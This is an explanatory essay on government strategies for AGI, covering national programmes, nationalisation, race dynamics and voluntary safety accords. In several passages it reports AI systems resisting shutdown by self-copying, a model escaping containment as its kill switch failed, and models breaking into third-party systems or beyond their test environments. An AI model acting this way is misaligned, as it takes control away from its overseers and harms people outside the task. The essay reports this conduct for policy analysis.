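# How governments might manage artificial general intelligence: strategies, policy options and their reception

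## What AGI is and why governments treat it as a strategic technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several large technology companies are trying to build it. Some governments, and many of the analysts who advise them, think it could change the balance of power between states as nuclear weapons did, though other analysts reject the comparison. Proposals for managing AGI range from a national crash programme to an international ban. Most of the literature is American and usually written for officials in Washington, which influences what it treats as a problem.

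### The basic terms

Today's AI systems run on models, which are programs that learn from data. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the program's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the trained weights has the model. Both training and running a model take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply.

A frontier developer is a company or body that trains the most capable models of its time. Because those models keep changing, the term is awkward to define in a rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold. Such a definition still applies if new training methods need less compute, but it gives inspectors no number to check.

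Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The route to it that most worries analysts is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written around the end of 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained why this could happen quickly. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which the developer can then use to run many copies of the model at once, the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. If each copy were as good at AI research as the best handful of people in a laboratory, the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude, and its discoveries would go into the next model. Bengio wrote that some experts estimate that going from AGI to superintelligence would take anywhere from a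 few months to a few years, but that nothing guarantees it will happen.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, adds in its glossary that there is no clear way to regain control. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

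In late 2026, private companies build the leading models. AI does a growing share of the research inside those companies, so the loop Bengio described has partly begun, though people still supervise it. China's best models trail the American ones by some months.

### How a definition changes the urgency

Jim Mitre is a vice president of RAND, an American research organisation with a long record of work on defence. In March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones.

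Whether that model is AGI depends on the definition. A government that reserves the term for AI able to do most intellectual work could reasonably say it isn't, because the model might still miscount the objects in a photograph or reason badly about physical space. Bengio and colleagues still found these weaknesses in leading systems at the start of 2026. If that government had tied its contingency plans to the arrival of AGI, it would not use them. A government that asked whether AI could do one militarily important job at expert level would call an emergency meeting about the same model.

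In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". They argue that governments should plan anyway, because a government that assumes AGI won't arrive will have no ideas ready if it does. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 commentary in The Dispatch, says more bluntly that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says on its page that it aims to move past the argument over definitions and study real-world implications. That approach suits planners better than legislators, since a statute has to say which systems it covers.

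### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

American terminology became harder to follow on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the definition of AI already in the US Code and leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and an ordinary weather-forecasting program would seem to meet it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

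"Superintelligence" now has two meanings in the United States. The technical sense refers to a hypothetical technology that is possibly beyond human control, while the official sense includes technology that has been in use for decades. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, the official sense of the word would have included weather forecasting. Usage varies even within the government, and Giella found both "artificial intelligence" and the new term on the websites of several departments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near real superintelligence. From here on, "superintelligence" as one word always has the technical sense. "Super Intelligence" appears only in official names, such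 as the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force that has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

### Why governments call it strategic

American executive orders explicitly describe AI in strategic terms. A November 2025 order launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, and placed the country "in a race for global technology dominance", according to the text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). A month later, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tied AI leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". A June 2026 order has a more defensive side. It presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the interpretation in the Congressional Research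 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These passages concern AI in general and can't easily be read as a policy on AGI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, comes closer. It concludes that governments must prepare for a range of futures, including one in which somebody develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. Qiao and colleagues, many of them at Chinese institutions, list loss of control among catastrophic risks, but they judge crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing. Their study excludes military uses.

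In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published a list of five problems that would make AGI a matter of national security. American officials are more likely to have seen this list than any other, and Mitre drew on it in the Senate.

They call the first "wonder weapons", capabilities that appear suddenly and could decide a war. Mitre's example is a model so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. This remains a conjecture, though it is easier to picture with a million expert programmers working at once. The attacker would also have to stake everything on a weapon it had never used. Documented uses are more modest; Bengio and colleagues note that security analyses by AI companies indicate that groups associated with states use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. If such a weapon were possible, its owner might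 gain a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from building AGI first.

AGI could also shift power without producing a single decisive weapon. Mitre names several balances on which armed forces depend, including the one between hiding and searching. Missile submarines, for example, are useful for retaliation because they are hard to find. If AGI could detect them in noisy ocean sensor data, a country that had spent decades building them would lose much of its security, and the advantage would go to whichever navy had deployed the sensors and software. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. This is in tension with the first problem, because a government should hurry to be first if wonder weapons matter most, but might do better to spend on training, networks and procurement if adoption matters more.

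The third problem is that AGI could help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. Mitre describes a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help, and Mitre points out that knowing how to make a weapon is different from making one. But he worries that the practical barriers are falling too, partly because AI agents can carry out some of the tasks themselves.

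"Artificial entities" are AI systems autonomous enough to count as actors in their own right. The fear of such systems doesn't assume that they would hate anyone. Bengio argues that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, and so has a reason to make itself hard to switch off, for instance by copying itself to other computers. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed, according to a headline carried by TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Such an escape falls far short of making an AI an independent power in world affairs, but the reported failures were in containment and the kill switch, the two safeguards planners would want to rely on.

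The last concern is instability on the way to AGI, which could do harm even if AGI never arrived. If a nuclear-armed government becomes convinced that a rival's next training run will give the rival a decisive lead, it has a motive to act before the run ends, by sabotage or worse. The motive is just as strong if the government is wrong. Mitre argues more generally that the risk of conflict depends on what states believe about each other's capabilities and intentions as well as on the capabilities themselves. Rivals form those beliefs partly from official talk of a race for dominance.

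Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk, summarized by the research firm NSI in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A country that rushes to obtain a wonder weapon before its rivals gives them more reason to panic and its own engineers less time to ensure they can control what they build. Bengio makes the same objection to racing and adds a danger that Mitre and Predd do not list separately: whoever controls a superintelligence, including a government, could use it to escape democratic checks or even stage a coup from within. The omission is understandable in advice written for a national security establishment, but it matters for any strategy that would give the state control of AGI.

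### What a state can do

In Mitre's video version of the testimony, he named as one of the challenges that the government is not the one developing the technology. A state that wants to steer it has roughly ten instruments:

- Ownership: the state takes over AI companies or their most advanced work, which is nationalisation.
- Funding: it pays for research, data centres or power supply.
- Procurement: it buys AI systems and writes its conditions into the contract.
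- Compelled production: it orders a company by law to make something, or to serve the state first.
- Licensing: it forbids developers to train or release certain models without permission.
- Testing: it examines models for dangerous abilities, or has outsiders do so.
- Export controls: it restricts the sale of chips and other technology to foreign buyers.
- Security rules: it requires developers to guard model weights and vet their staff.
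- Intelligence work: it spies on foreign projects and catches spies in its own.
- Treaties: it accepts limits that other states accept too, preferably with a means of checking.

Each of these can be mild or severe. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the American order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, and that earlier drafts had set 90. A law could make the same access compulsory. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is not on the list because it is voluntary.

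The competing strategies combine these instruments differently, and they can be sorted by who directs development at home and how the state deals with its rivals.

| Strategy | Who directs development at home | How the state deals with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| National programme | The state | Tries to get there first |
| Private development with government support and voluntary commitments | Companies | Tries to stay ahead |
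| Private development under licences, testing and a power to block | Companies, within limits the state enforces | Leaves the question open |
| Deterrence, restraint and resilience | Leaves the question open | Threatens them, holds back, or prepares to absorb harm |
| International projects, inspection and prohibition | A joint body, or nobody if there is a ban | Makes agreements with them |

The blanks in the table explain some of the confusion in the debate, since people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions. A government could license its companies while threatening to sabotage a rival's project, or run a national programme while negotiating a treaty. Bengio considers outright nationalisation unlikely and favours combining treaties abroad with partnerships in which companies do frontier work under a secured government umbrella. When he wrote, he knew of no reliable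 way to verify that a state was keeping such a treaty.

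## A national programme to build AGI first

Supporters of a national programme want the state to direct AGI development and finish before any rival. Their model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime US effort that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in industry, but that working at an AI company had changed his mind.

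### The case for a state project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A company that owned such a system would own the most powerful weapon in the world. American firms make parts for nuclear weapons, but none is allowed to possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner would have given companies a larger role than that in a superintelligence project, but he didn't want a chief executive to have sole command of the system. He added that AI companies' arrangements for restraining themselves had collapsed at their first test. He presumably meant November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

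He thought the threat of espionage alone was enough to justify the project, because a company that can't protect its model weights is also building for its country's rivals. He doubted that a private company could manage the strict vetting, constant staff monitoring and guarded data centres needed to keep out a major power's intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's investigation, claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check that claim, and the report acknowledges that a national project would be hard to secure too.

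People who fear loss of control may be more persuaded by the argument that a single project with a clear lead over China could use part of that lead to work on safety. If one of several competing companies stops for three months because its safety tests gave an ambiguous result, another may overtake it. Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow, because the facts might change every week once AI began to improve itself rapidly. He wasn't confident that the government would manage this well, but he thought start-ups would do it worse.

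He presented this mainly as a forecast. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and the project to be running by 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, officials are clearly more worried than they were in 2024, but the laboratories are still separate companies competing for customers.

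### From an essay to official advice

Five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposes that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would outdo the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. They approved the report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), but Congress has not created the programme.

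The commissioners explained their recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), arguing that whichever country leads in technologies that reward the first mover will tip the balance of power and collect the economic benefits far into the century. Their findings on AI don't obviously support a crash programme. The commissioners put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, and judged China's results mixed. They also blamed some of China's difficulties on the inefficiency of state-directed innovation, though they were recommending roughly the same approach for AGI. A defender of the programme could point to the commissioners' own examples of Chinese state programmes that worked, including the one that produced an atomic bomb in 1964. But an atomic bomb is a clearer goal than AGI, for which there is no agreed test.

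*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, to Donald Trump's transition team, proposes running several "moonshot" programmes at once. It argues that because AGI depends on more than hardware, the country can try different methods in parallel. One programme, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine programme, would put a general in charge of building a computing cluster on a military base near Washington. The memo cites two Beijing institutes that openly aim for AGI, and notes that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022. It also asks the National Security Council to prepare ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn into weapons.

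Parallel programmes would avoid relying on a single method, but they would give up much of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a merger. Spies would have more targets, and each team would have a reason to keep going while another paused. The think tank left the decision on nationalisation to the new administration.

### Degrees of control and their legal basis

A government can direct a laboratory without owning it. The mildest method is a contract, in which the Pentagon buys a model and attaches conditions such as secure premises and staff with security clearances. This relies on the government's ordinary power to buy things and to decide who may see classified information. A company can refuse the terms, though refusing can harm it. During a dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American AI company to receive that designation, according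 to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026).

Government control of AGI development can grow one measure at a time. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 report from the research group Convergence Analysis, calls this process "soft nationalization". It argues that the government can meet its security needs in nearly every scenario by combining such measures, and would turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort. The report calls the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", noting that the AI industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding.

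The strongest measure short of ownership is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. The president can use it to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and to direct the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a president might use the second power to claim so much compute that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Act itself lets the president control a civilian market in this way only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

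Claw Times, summarising an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that Trump administration officials have explored several legal means of directing or commandeering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including a threat to make one company hand over its technology on the government's terms. The companies have made it easier to argue for state control. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that withholds a model for this reason has conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

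Companies can challenge such measures in court, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and severe regulation can count as a taking. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* explains that judges would weigh the economic harm, the investors' expectations and the nature of the government's action. Companies could bring such claims over compulsory licences, limits on compute or forced sharing of models if these destroyed their business.

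A merged public-private project, the form Aschenbrenner expected, goes further. Cloud companies, laboratories and the government would set up a joint venture, and the companies would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. If everyone agreed, they could create it through contracts alone. Competitors who pool their research normally risk an antitrust case, but the Defense Production Act gives them a defence if they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. Congress would have to fund the project. Aschenbrenner wanted the Senate to confirm its leaders, because the Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress.

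If a company refused to merge, a president might turn to emergency powers, but declaring a national emergency activates only powers that Congress has already written into law. The best-known law granting economic emergency powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, concerns property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure.

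The government could take full ownership of AI companies through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. Congress could authorise this, but the government would have to pay the owners fair value for some of the most expensive companies in the world, and the researchers would be free to resign. After a dozen conversations with former officials and other experts, The Atlantic concluded that full seizure is "in all likelihood not going to happen". A partial stake would be cheaper, and TBPN Digest sees the government's 2025 deal for shares in Intel as a closer parallel for Anthropic than the Manhattan Project.

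### How a central project would work

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She asks how it could reduce the danger if it did. Her answer draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and much of it concerns the ability to stop development.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. AI companies already use increases in effective compute as a trigger for testing. When the proposal was written, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis.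 In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers could have a representative argue for them anonymously.

Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to act on the warnings by forbidding the training of a new model or refusing to widen an existing model's permissions. The board would also limit how far AI could speed up the project's own research. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause, and at each checkpoint the project would have to show that it was safe to continue. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Other divisions would plan for theft of the weights, a foreign attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power, and would develop verification technology in case governments agreed on limits.

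Under this design, a project founded to win a race would have to be ready to abandon it, as Hastings-Woodhouse openly acknowledges. The hard part would be political, because a president who had promised to beat China would have to accept the board's veto, perhaps while intelligence reports indicated that China was catching up. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for using a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible.

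### Money and compute

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated the scale of such a project for the research group Epoch AI. At their peaks the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, or $122 billion today, and the Apollo moon programme about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 per cent going on hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expected that figure to improve by 30 per cent a year. The training run would last 100 days and use 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, with less precise arithmetic doubling the speed:

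0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (100 × 24 × 3,600) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

A second calculation, from Nvidia's projected sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate was roughly 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power if the government used the Defense Production Act to prioritise their orders. They also warned that developers need time for test runs before each large increase in scale, and that more money can't shorten this time by much.

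Private spending has since passed these sums. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of US GDP and roughly four times the Apollo rate. This spending removes most of the financial case for a state programme.

The case for pooling compute is stronger. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. A state with legal powers over the American share could use far more chips for one training run than any company can. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. But this would take chips from paying customers, whose money helps finance the next generation of chips.

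### Public ownership on grounds of democracy and jobs

In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman made a case for nationalisation that doesn't depend on a race with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He is appalled that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent yet continues to develop it. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, on his reading, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The public can't see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether their apocalyptic forecasts are sincere or a way to attract investors.

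Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that private executives shouldn't hold this much power, but they would want different things from a public owner. An owner who answered to voters could slow automation to protect jobs, or share out the profits, and a crash programme would leave little room for either. Ackerman also believes the industry is a financial bubble. If he is right, a government that paid market value would overpay for the companies with taxpayers' money. State ownership would also put the models under whichever president held office, so its value for democracy would depend on the checks that came with it.

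### A race that both sides could lose

*Against Aschenbrenner* faults *Situational Awareness* for neglecting the option of a pause and for undue pessimism about international cooperation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, went further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticised the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly and denies its adversaries chips. Tegmark called the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because he expected people to build AGI before they knew how to control it, which would leave the winner no better off than the loser.

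He proposed that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable systems for specific goals, under national safety standards. AGI would wait, like an unapproved drug, until its developers could offer a numerical safety guarantee of the kind regulators demand for nuclear reactors. He expected the United States and China to each adopt such rules out of self-interest and coordinate them later.

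One reader commented on the essay that the dispute depends on whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei thinks the second far more likely. Another wrote that staying out of the race requires an agreement, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate have a poor record. Demand for frontier language models has also weakened Tegmark's claim that, for now, AGI would add little beyond what tools provide. Epoch AI reports that this demand has grown explosively, especially for coding and agentic tasks, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These models fall short of AGI, but their sales show how much customers will pay for generality, and so what a government would give up by forbidding more general systems.

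Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the assumptions behind the race and ask what else follows from them, taking no position on how likely loss of control is. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this and act to survive. The advantage would have to come suddenly, or rivals would keep pace. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, or a nuclear power could still deter the winner. A government that believed all this about a rival's project would have strong reasons to attack it before it was finished.

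Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project could avoid that danger in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, power use and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would not have the lead Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because stopping Chinese spies from stealing the research and keeping up cheaply gives China more reason to use force.

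Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to dangers at home. They argue that a sudden jump in capability leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and that anyone able to defeat China's armed forces with it could also overpower Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their argument, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Berg and Ho had already warned that such a war could deprive a national project of hardware.

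Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma: both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

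| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent, so with these numbers even poor verification would be enough.

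Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too, and inspectors would find it hard to provide that much certainty.

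The two examples differ because of how well a country expects to do if it races alone. In the table it does badly, scoring 2 compared with 10 under mutual restraint, while in the second example it avoids disaster nine times out of ten. Supporters of a national programme would score racing alone higher. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move leaves both worse off than if both held back.

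Aschenbrenner had reasons for a higher number. He argued that a clear lead would allow caution, and that the United States could offer countries that gave up their own projects a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. A government that believed the promise would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could provide enough reassurance when survival is at stake. Supporters could also reply that China would hesitate to strike data centres in a nuclear-armed country. Katzke and Futerman answer that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might look containable to the government ordering it, though neither side can show what China would do.

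Their confidence in verification is harder to defend now. They expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But in 2026 companies are building enormous data centres for ordinary business, and nobody can tell from a satellite photograph what the chips inside are computing.

Supporters could also drop the assumption that AGI would give a sudden, decisive advantage. China would then have little reason to attack an American project, but there would also be little reason to rush one. The United States could instead try to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman say does not require a race to superintelligence.

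## Private development with government support and voluntary commitments

American policy already aims for a general lead in technology, and it mostly leaves private companies to build AI. The government helps them build it, buys some of what they make and asks them to regulate themselves. In 2026 the companies' own safety failures strained that arrangement, and their leaders began to propose limits on what the companies would build.

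### The case for leaving development to companies

Adam Thierer, a long-standing critic of technology regulation, argues for private AI development in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When he wrote it in June 2026, politicians on both the left and right wanted the state to own part of the industry. Senator Sanders had proposed that the public take half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, using "soft" more narrowly than Convergence Analysis does. He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

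His main argument is that markets show what works. Nobody knows in advance which training method, product or safety technique will succeed, so it helps to have many firms trying different ones. A firm that chooses badly loses customers to a rival that chose better. If the government co-owned the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support, and there might be no rival left to reveal their mistakes. Competition also spreads the benefits, because companies have to cut prices or improve their products to win customers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, add that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

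Companies also know more than any regulator about the models they are training. Aschenbrenner favoured a state project because he worried that rules would lag behind the technology, but a defender of private development can share this worry and conclude that officials would always be working with outdated information.

Thierer also says that central control endangers speech and freedom. People use the same few models to write, study and read about politics, so a government that controlled those models could influence much of what citizens read. It could also punish a company that displeased it. Ownership would give officials more leverage, and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute suggests that they will use whatever leverage they have.

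I think the argument from discovery is strongest where a mistake is recoverable and falls on the people who chose to take the risk.

A company that sells a bad word processor loses customers, but AI can also harm people who aren't customers. When one of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, the victims had never agreed to take part. Thierer would deal with such problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Liability law is one such set of rules and would make a company pay for a break-in, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

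### What the government still does

Private development in this form still needs an active state. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 told agencies to remove rules that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funds. It also gave the government a long list of jobs:

- Energy: keep existing power plants running, strengthen the grid and add new sources such as nuclear and geothermal power.
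- Permits: shorten environmental reviews for data centres and open federal land to them.
- Procurement: adopt AI across government, but buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".
- Chips: rebuild American manufacturing, sell American AI to allies and enforce export controls against adversaries.
- Testing: evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

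The procurement condition is hard to reconcile with the case against political control, because officials have to decide what counts as bias. Data centres have also become a political problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* (2026) describes nationwide opposition over electricity demand and utility bills.

The US government has imposed few formal requirements on AI developers. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, 2026). In August the administration met with the largest companies and settled on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but it didn't publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the confusion that the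 meeting was supposed to end.

The government can still act forcefully. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Developers that saw this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. People who fear political abuse should arguably prefer a published law to an unpublished framework, because outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the framework evenly.

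### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended but didn't sign (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The document has one page of text and one of signatures.

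The accord followed embarrassing disclosures from three AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered third-party systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

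1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
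4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why the rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America. He suggested a ten-person board to police the industry, and days later announced the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating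 ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

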